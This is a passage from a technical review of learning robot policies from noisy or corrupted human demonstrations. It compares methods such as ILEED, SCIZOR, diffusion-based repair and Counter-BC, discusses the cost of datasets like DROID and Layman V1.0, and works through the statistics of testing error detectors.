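The same approach works for any clean share strictly between 0 and 1, as long as the learner knows that share. If clean recordings are rare, most comparisons are between two bad ones and provide no information. At a clean share of 5%, only 9.5% of random pairs contain one clean and one bad recording.

A ranking can also be used to learn a reward function. The policy can then do better than any of the demonstrations, but only by practicing in the environment.

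### Who recorded what

Knowing who made each recording costs almost nothing, and it helps because careless people tend to be careless throughout. ILEED, a method from 2022, uses this to estimate each demonstrator's skill while learning the policy. In a simplified version with A possible actions, demonstrator i behaves as

πᵢ(a|s) = qᵢ π(a|s) + (1 − qᵢ)/A,

where qᵢ is the person's skill, and an unskilled person acts at random.

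A skilled minority can outvote an unskilled majority in this model. Suppose there are ten possible actions, and the learner estimates from the rest of the task that 40 people have a skill of 0.95 and 60 have a skill of 0.5. The 40 drop the tea bag in and the 60 put it aside. Each skilled person's vote multiplies the odds that an action is correct by 191, and each unskilled person's vote multiplies them by 11. In natural logarithms, the 40 skilled votes add up to 210 and the other 60 to 144, so the learner drops the bag in.

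This works only because the two groups differ elsewhere in the task. If the 60 people do everything else as well as the 40, their votes count equally and the majority wins. ILEED also lets skill vary between states, because someone may be good at pouring and bad at grasping. That is more realistic, but it makes a person's record elsewhere weaker evidence about the disputed step.

### Trial runs

Trial runs provide evidence that doesn't depend on the demonstrators. Chen, Lessing and colleagues run a first policy and train a classifier to tell its successful attempts from its failed ones. They then score the original demonstrations with the classifier, discard those with low scores, and train a new policy on the rest.

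The clean recordings can be a minority, but the first policy has to succeed sometimes. If only 1% of the recordings were correct, 100 attempts would produce about one success. Complete successes would be far rarer in the earlier task with ten decisions, each right 40% of the time. The engineer would then have to judge parts of the task separately.

Robot trials take time and require someone to reset the scene and decide whether each attempt succeeded. Failed attempts can also be dangerous, as when a robot learns to pour boiling water by trial and error.

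### Estimates of progress

SCIZOR, a method from 2025, avoids trials by estimating progress from the recordings. It trains a network to predict how far the task has advanced between two moments in a recording. If the prediction is much smaller than the time that passed, the person was probably stuck or hesitating, and SCIZOR removes that part. It also removes near-duplicates so that common movements don't dominate the data.

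SCIZOR requires only computing time, with no labels or robot, and it suits the struggling users described earlier. But the network learns what normal progress looks like from the same recordings. Someone who skips the tea bag moves quickly from an empty cup to a full one, which looks like excellent progress. If most people struggle at the same point, a long delay there also counts as normal. SCIZOR therefore can't determine which of two consistent groups is right.

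### Repairing demonstrations

Weighting and filtering waste the useful parts of a bad recording. *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning With Diffusion Models* repairs some of the data that its filter rejects. A diffusion model is a network that learns to remove deliberately added noise from data step by step. The method trains one such model to restore an action from the state and another to restore a state from the action. Two more networks estimate how much noise to remove, so that slightly damaged data change only a little.

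The paper states that its method relies on a clean majority. The filter accepts the most normal-looking half of the states and half of the actions, and the diffusion models learn only from pairs in which it accepted both. The paper calls this accepted half "trusted data", although nobody has verified it. Success at picking up an object collapsed when the filter accepted less than half. Accepting more also lowered success, which was only 54% when the filter accepted 90%.

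The paper describes the peak at 50% as matching the majority-clean assumption. But about 80% of the data was clean, so a perfect filter would have accepted about that much. The peak more likely reflects a trade-off between letting noise through and discarding too much data.

Further tests on the same task varied the type of noise, which always affected 20% of the states and 20% of the actions.

| Type of noise | Cloning | Cloning after restoration |
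|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 44% | 91% |
| Laplacian (more extreme values) | 54% | 87% |
| Uniform | 75% | 72% |
| Gaussian with a constant offset | 9% | 76% |
| Uniform with a constant offset | 0% | 36% |
| Half Gaussian, half uniform | 18% | 82% |
| Gaussian around two opposite offsets | 45% | 89% |

Compared with cloning, the method did worst on uniform noise without an offset. The filter looks for points in sparsely populated regions, and uniform noise leaves few of them. Cloning suffered most from a constant offset, which makes the errors all point in the same direction. Restoration still recovered much of the lost performance, but these errors affected only a fifth of the states and actions, not a majority.

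The repair depends on the filter. When the experimenters accepted half of the states and actions at random, success was only 51%, compared with 45% for the noisy data. With the real filter, restoration also improved other learning methods, raising the success rate of a policy that is itself a diffusion model from 26% to 97%. According to the paper, the method doesn't yet correct demonstrations that are suboptimal but free of noise, so it would not fix one that leaves out the tea bag.

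### Looking for the intended action

Counter-BC, the method by Sagheb and Losey described earlier, also keeps every recording. It needs no labels or trials, but it takes longer to train than cloning does, and the user has to choose the radius Δ.

The method doesn't need a clean majority in the usual sense, because no recorded action has to be exactly right. Suppose pouring correctly means tilting the kettle to 60 degrees, and three people tilt it to 52, 58 and 69 degrees. With a radius of 10 degrees, only tilts between 59 and 62 degrees are consistent with all three people's intentions, so the policy ends up close to the right angle even though nobody demonstrated it.

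The errors have to go in different directions. If the three people tilt the kettle to 50, 52 and 54 degrees, they could have been aiming for any angle from 44 to 60, and the recordings give no reason to choose 60.

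## Why clean and realistically corrupted datasets are hard to collect

Most substitutes for the clean-majority assumption need some demonstrations that people have checked, and these are scarce. Demonstrations with real mistakes are also scarce, and a fair test of any robust method needs them.

### The cost of large datasets

Robot demonstrations take a lot of labor to collect because someone usually has to operate a robot for each one. The usual method is teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot with a controller, a virtual-reality headset or a second robot arm. In the teleoperation project described in *DROID* (Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024), 50 people with 18 copies of the same robot spent 12 months recording 76,000 successful demonstrations in 564 scenes. The recordings total 350 hours, an average of seven hours per person.

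Later datasets are larger. *RoboMIND 2.0* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) includes recordings of six types of two-armed robot. *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (Allshire, Singh and colleagues, 2026) introduces ABC-130K, which it calls the largest open teleoperation dataset to date.

| Dataset | Demonstrations | Hours | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROID | 76,000 | 350 | 17 seconds |
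| RoboMIND 2.0 | 310,000 | over 1,000 | 12 seconds |
| AgiBot World | 1 million | 3,000 | 11 seconds |
| ABC-130K | 134,806 | 3,553 | 95 seconds |

*Open X-Embodiment* (2023) pooled existing datasets to gather more than a million demonstrations from 22 types of robot. Pooling saves recording time but mixes data collected to different standards. Allshire and colleagues find the combined dataset hard to use because its quality varies widely and its descriptions of tasks and actions are unreliable.

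Recording an hour of demonstrations takes much more than an hour of work. In *Zetta-RSR* (2026), two operators worked four eight-hour days, including preparation, resets and breaks, to record 24 hours of demonstrations, or 2.7 person-hours per recorded hour. In *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026), teleoperation took two people and yielded about 14 minutes of demonstrations per person-hour, or 4.3 person-hours per recorded hour. At these rates, ABC-130K would have taken between 9,500 and 15,000 person-hours, which is five to eight years of full-time work for one person.

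Estimates of the price differ even more. *PyRUA-DataFarm* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) estimates that labor for one hour of data costs $290 in North America, and cites a quote of $117 for teleoperation in China. At those prices, a dataset the size of ABC-130K would cost between $420,000 and $1 million. *SUN* (2026) assumes $7.25 per hour of teleoperation, which would lower the total to $26,000, but this estimate uses a low wage and counts only the time spent actively collecting data.

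Robots add to the cost of collecting demonstrations. Allshire and colleagues give a price of $30,000 for the robot used in AgiBot World, while *MolmoAct2* (2026) describes a complete two-armed recording setup for under $6,000.

A small trusted set can be quick to collect if the task is simple. In *Real2Sem2Real* (2026), each teleoperated demonstration took about 48 seconds including the reset, so 150 of them took about two hours. Harder tasks need a skilled operator. For *Duet* (2026), the team's most experienced operator performed the robot tasks, sometimes with an assistant who reset the workspace between attempts. The work must also be repeated for different tasks, because a trusted set for making tea is of little use for folding laundry.

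### Generated demonstrations

Software can now produce some demonstrations for less. In the DataFarm project, Zhang and colleagues gave a coding agent one recording of a robot in its workspace. The agent rebuilt the task in a simulator and wrote a program to perform it. A video model made the simulated images look real. An hour of data cost $107 on average. Policies trained only on these data succeeded in 93 of 100 trials on a real robot, compared with 84 for policies trained on the same number of teleoperated demonstrations.

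The risk is coherent corruption. If the program leaves out the tea bag, every demonstration will too, leaving no clean minority to find. Zhang and colleagues guard against this by testing the program with checks that the agent writing it cannot read, and by having a separate reviewer compare each video with the simulation. *Real2Sem2Real* has a similar weakness, since it generates 2,000 demonstrations from one video of a person. The process takes about two and a half hours, mostly computing time, so the person making the video should be careful.

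### What a success label misses

The simplest quality check is whether the attempt succeeded. Khazatsky and colleagues had the collectors mark this themselves, which gave about 16,000 failures, or 17% of all attempts, besides the 76,000 successes. This is evidence for the clean-majority assumption, which authors usually defend without data. It suggests that most attempts succeed when the collectors work at research institutions, follow a shared protocol and know what the task is.

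A success label describes only the result. Someone can make a good cup of tea and leave the oven on, or swing a full kettle past another person's hand on the way to the cup. A policy that learns from demonstrations labeled successful may repeat these dangerous actions.

Hou and colleagues check for twelve kinds of problem, many of which can occur in a successful demonstration. The robot may bump into a cabinet, push aside an object that should stay still, move too fast or need several attempts to grasp something. *MolmoAct2* filtered idle periods out of even the successful DROID demonstrations and rewrote their language instructions before using them for training.

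A stricter check can also remove useful data. Hou and colleagues count repeated grasps as a fault, but a robot that misses its first grasp has to try again. If inspectors discard every recording with a second attempt, the policy has no examples of this recovery and may be more prone to compounding error.

### The cost of checking

Checking recordings thoroughly takes a lot of skilled work. Hou and colleagues first inspect a random sample of each day's recordings and report any problems to the operators. Quality-control staff then review the remaining videos, frame by frame or in slow motion, and note the time of each fault. One person working full-time would need about six months to watch 1,000 hours of video once at normal speed. *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* (2026) notes that researchers have turned to automated review because manual review is so burdensome, and that BridgeData V2,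 with over 60,000 demonstrations, still contains poor ones.

Checking for a clean majority is much easier than finding every error. If at least half of a large dataset were corrupted, five recordings chosen at random would all be clean at most about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). An expert who watches five random recordings and finds no mistakes therefore has good evidence that most of the dataset is clean. If one or two are bad, the expert has to watch more recordings.

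A trusted set needs a higher standard. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of its recordings are corrupted, an expert would have to check 299 chosen at random and find no errors. This check could still miss a backdoor, or a mistake that occurs only in a rare situation, such as when the kettle is empty. The check also assumes the expert can recognize a bad demonstration by watching it, which is not always possible.

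### How operator skill affects the policy

The operator's skill matters even when every demonstration succeeds. In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) asked six people to control simulated robots and record 50 demonstrations each per task for a collection called robomimic. Two were experienced operators, two were adequate and two were inexperienced. *Freeze, Don't Clone* (2026) still used these recordings and describes all 300 demonstrations for each task as successful.

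The table shows how often the learned policies succeeded. The policies received the exact positions of objects instead of camera images.

| Operators | Move a can: cloning | Move a can: cloning with memory | Put a nut on a peg: cloning | Put a nut on a peg: cloning with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (100 demonstrations) | 57% | 92% | 22% | 39% |
| Adequate (100) | 72% | 95% | 27% | 45% |
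| Experienced (100) | 83% | 99% | 59% | 66% |
| Experienced and inexperienced (200) | 76% | 100% | 47% | 73% |

Whether the same demonstrations help or harm can depend on the learning method. On the nut task, adding inexperienced operators' demonstrations to those of experienced operators lowered the success rate of plain cloning from 59% to 47%, but raised that of a policy that remembers earlier steps from 66% to 73%. Better operators still gave better data, since the policy with memory reached 84% with 200 demonstrations from one experienced operator.

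Each skill group contained only two people, so some of these differences may come from personal habits. The percentages are also higher than an engineer could expect in practice, because Mandlekar and colleagues tested each policy at many points during training and reported its best result. When they instead chose the version with the lowest loss on held-out data, success was 10% to 100% lower in relative terms. Allshire and colleagues found no significant correlation between this loss and success on real robots, although errors in the predicted actions did correlate with success. Comparing two datasets reliably may therefore require running a policy trained on each.

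### A dataset with equal numbers of successes and failures

Mandlekar and colleagues also made a small dataset called Can-Paired. One operator recorded two demonstrations from each of 100 starting positions of the can, placing the can correctly in one and throwing it out of the bin in the other. Half of the recordings therefore show the same deliberate mistake, and in that case the swap argument rules out any guarantee.

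Plain cloning succeeded 64% of the time and cloning with memory 70%. Both rates are somewhat higher than the 50% expected from a policy that copied the two behaviors equally often, perhaps partly because they are again the best rates reached during training.

The comparison also included offline reinforcement learning methods, which trained with a reward for completing the task and so had evidence of which recordings were good. IRIS succeeded 75% of the time, but BCQ and CQL succeeded only 45% and 6% of the time. In principle, knowing which demonstrations succeeded resolves the ambiguity, but a learning algorithm may still use that information poorly.

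### Why manufactured errors can be too easy to find

Most robust imitation experiments described so far used artificial errors. Researchers reversed a good policy's actions, replaced them with random ones or added noise. This takes little effort, and it gives them exact labels and any corruption rate they want.

A random action is often easy to detect because it doesn't fit the steps before and after it. People's mistakes usually last longer, and the actions in them fit together. For example, someone who misjudges the position of a cup may move smoothly to the wrong place, lower the gripper, close it on nothing and start again. Each action is reasonable given what the person believes. Hussein and Begum consider random noise far easier to deal with than human mistakes.

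Mandlekar and colleagues showed that a method's success on machine-generated data may not carry over to human data. They recorded a reinforcement learning agent at different stages of its training, much as the RIL-Co experiments did. On these recordings of the can task, BCQ succeeded 75% of the time and cloning with memory 69%. On recordings by six people, BCQ fell to 63% while cloning with memory rose to 100%. *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (2026) likewise reports that some effects seen with human demonstrations, such as the large benefit of committing to several actions at a time, are often weaker with systematically generated data.

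Cutting an action out of a video does not remove its consequences. Hussein and Begum cut the dressing preparation from 50-Salads videos of people who made the dressing first, so a bowl of finished dressing may be on the table when the edited video begins. Someone who really forgot the dressing would have no such bowl. The correct examples came from the other half of the dataset, in which people cut and mixed the ingredients first. A detector could learn to recognize the bowl, or other differences between the two groups of people, without learning that a step is missing.

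Asking people to make mistakes avoids this problem. In Hussein and Begum's tea videos, the experimenters told participants to skip steps, so the later frames show the real consequences. But someone who leaves out the tea bag on purpose doesn't hesitate, or notice halfway through and go back for it, as someone who forgot it might.

However, BED missed deliberate mistakes more often than genuine ones, so staged errors are not always easier to detect. A good result on staged errors may therefore overestimate or underestimate how well a detector handles genuine mistakes.

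### Layman V1.0

Sojib and Begum collected Layman V1.0, a dataset of genuine mistakes. It contains 1,200 demonstrations and involved 15 people aged 18 to 30 who had never worked with robots. They steered the robot by tilting and turning a phone. Twelve of them each recorded 25 demonstrations per task on three simulated tasks, and five each recorded 20 per task on two real-robot tasks, which accounts for 1,100 of the demonstrations.

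The dataset has three types of error. In the spoon task, for example, the robot has to take a spoon from a holder and drop it into a coffee cup. In the first type of error, the operator struggles and knocks the holder out of place but eventually gets the spoon into the cup. In the second, the operator struggles and fails. In the third, the operator picks up the spoon efficiently and deliberately throws it on the table. The paper's first author, an expert, recorded the deliberate mistakes in simulation, and lay users recorded some on the real robot.

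The table lists all the success rates, some of which appeared earlier, for cloning with memory when these bad demonstrations replace 20% of the expert ones.

| Task | Expert data only | User struggled but succeeded | User failed | Mistake was deliberate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a block | 99% | 73% | 71% | 78% |
| Move a can | 69% | 60% | 59% | 64% |
| Put a nut on a peg | 57% | 25% | 23% | 45% |
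| Close a drawer (real robot) | 100% | 20% | 0% | 100% |
| Pick up a spoon (real robot) | 100% | 0% | 20% | 10% |

Genuine mistakes did more harm than deliberate ones on every task except the spoon task. Demonstrations that eventually succeeded did about as much harm as failures, so removing only the failures would have left much of the harm in place.

Some of the drop could come from having fewer expert demonstrations, since bad recordings replaced good ones. That effect is probably small, because success largely recovered after BED filtered the pools that contained failed attempts down to about 80% of their original size.

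These results seem to conflict with those of Mandlekar and colleagues, whose policies with memory improved with added data from inexperienced operators. Sojib and Begum suggest that the inefficient robomimic demonstrations helped because they covered more states. The studies also differ in that Mandlekar and colleagues added weaker demonstrations to the good ones, while Sojib and Begum replaced good demonstrations with weaker ones. The robomimic operators may also have struggled less than people using a robot for the first time.

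The real-robot results are the most dramatic but also the least certain. The drawer pool contained 56 good and 14 bad demonstrations, and the spoon pool contained 80 good and 20 bad. The success rates are all multiples of 10%, which suggests that each may be based on as few as ten trials. With so few trials, the differences between 0%, 10% and 20% on the spoon task could easily be due to chance, but the fall from 100% to 20% or less is too large to explain that way.

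The dataset also makes it hard to separate mistakes from personal style. The first author recorded the good demonstrations for every task except the nut task, where they came from robomimic. Lay users recorded the genuine mistakes. A detector could therefore do well by learning to recognize the author's way of moving. This might help explain why BED missed so many of the author's deliberate mistakes on the can task, although it missed none on the block task. A fairer test would include correct demonstrations by many people.

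### Other collections of genuine mistakes

The five non-experts in the later study by Sojib and colleagues got tired during the longer simulated tasks. Each recorded only 10 to 20 demonstrations, and some were incomplete. For the real robot, the researchers staged the mistakes themselves, because collecting corrupted demonstrations from lay users "poses safety risks".

The 16,000 failed attempts in DROID are a much larger source. The collectors were trying to succeed, and the failures were publicly released. However, methods that rely on agreement between demonstrations need many recordings of the same task, and DROID averages only about 160 attempts per scene, spread over several tasks. The failure label also doesn't identify what went wrong. Khazatsky and colleagues left these attempts out when they trained their own policies.

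Quality control could supply better labels. RoboMIND 2.0's inspectors note the time and type of every fault they find, which is the information needed to study error detection. But their goal is a clean dataset, so they discard the faulty recordings or have them redone.

Allshire and colleagues have released more than 100 hours of policies operating real robots, with scores for each attempt. The collection includes many failures, but these may look different from human failures because policies produced them.

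### Malicious demonstrations

Demonstrations by real attackers are even harder to obtain. People who struggle with a robot have no reason to hide it, and any study with beginners will record some of their mistakes. But an attacker wants the planted recordings to pass as normal. A company would find only the ones its checks could catch, so a dataset built from them would leave out the most successful attacks.

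Researchers can play the attacker, as in the poisoning experiments described earlier, but they may not behave like a real one. They know which defense they are testing and can make the attack too weak or unrealistically strong. A participant paid to sabotage a robot for an hour has little reason to spend weeks looking for a rare state to exploit. The throws in Can-Paired and Layman V1.0 are deliberate, but the demonstrators weren't trying to hide them.

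Collection can also be dangerous. If researchers consider it too risky to let beginners make accidental mistakes on a real robot, it is even harder to justify asking someone to make the robot pour boiling water on a counter. A simulator removes the physical danger, but researchers must still decide whether to publish the recordings, which could help others build defenses and could also show attackers what works.

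### What a small test can establish

Because real mistakes are hard to collect, most tests of error detection include only a few. In two of BED's tests, it caught all 20 bad demonstrations. If a detector misses a fraction p of bad demonstrations, it will catch all of n independent examples with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ.

For p = 0.14 and n = 20, this is about 5%. So a perfect result on 20 examples is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 14% at the 95% confidence level. The table gives the limit for other sample sizes.

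| Bad demonstrations, none missed | Upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Hussein and Begum's detector also missed no incorrect videos, but its largest test contained only eight, so its miss rate could be as high as 31% (the one-sided 95% confidence limit). If the same incorrect videos appeared in several tests, combining the results would count them more than once.

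Even these limits are too optimistic if one person's mistakes resemble one another. BED caught all 20 spoon demonstrations in which users struggled but succeeded, but at most five people recorded them. If a detector tends to catch either all of a person's mistakes or none, the effective sample size is five rather than 20, and the limit is 45%. The other perfect result was on deliberate mistakes in lifting a block, all made by one person.

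For ordinary mistakes, a miss rate of 14% may be acceptable. In a pool of 80 good and 20 bad demonstrations, it would leave about three bad ones, and BED's results on the nut task show that a policy can do well with more than that. A safety claim might require a miss rate of at most 1%. Testing for that would take 299 natural failures of a single task, which at DROID's failure rate means about 1,700 attempts, preferably by many different people.

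These limits all depend on future mistakes resembling those in the test, so they do not apply to an attacker, who can try different kinds of bad demonstration until the detector misses one.
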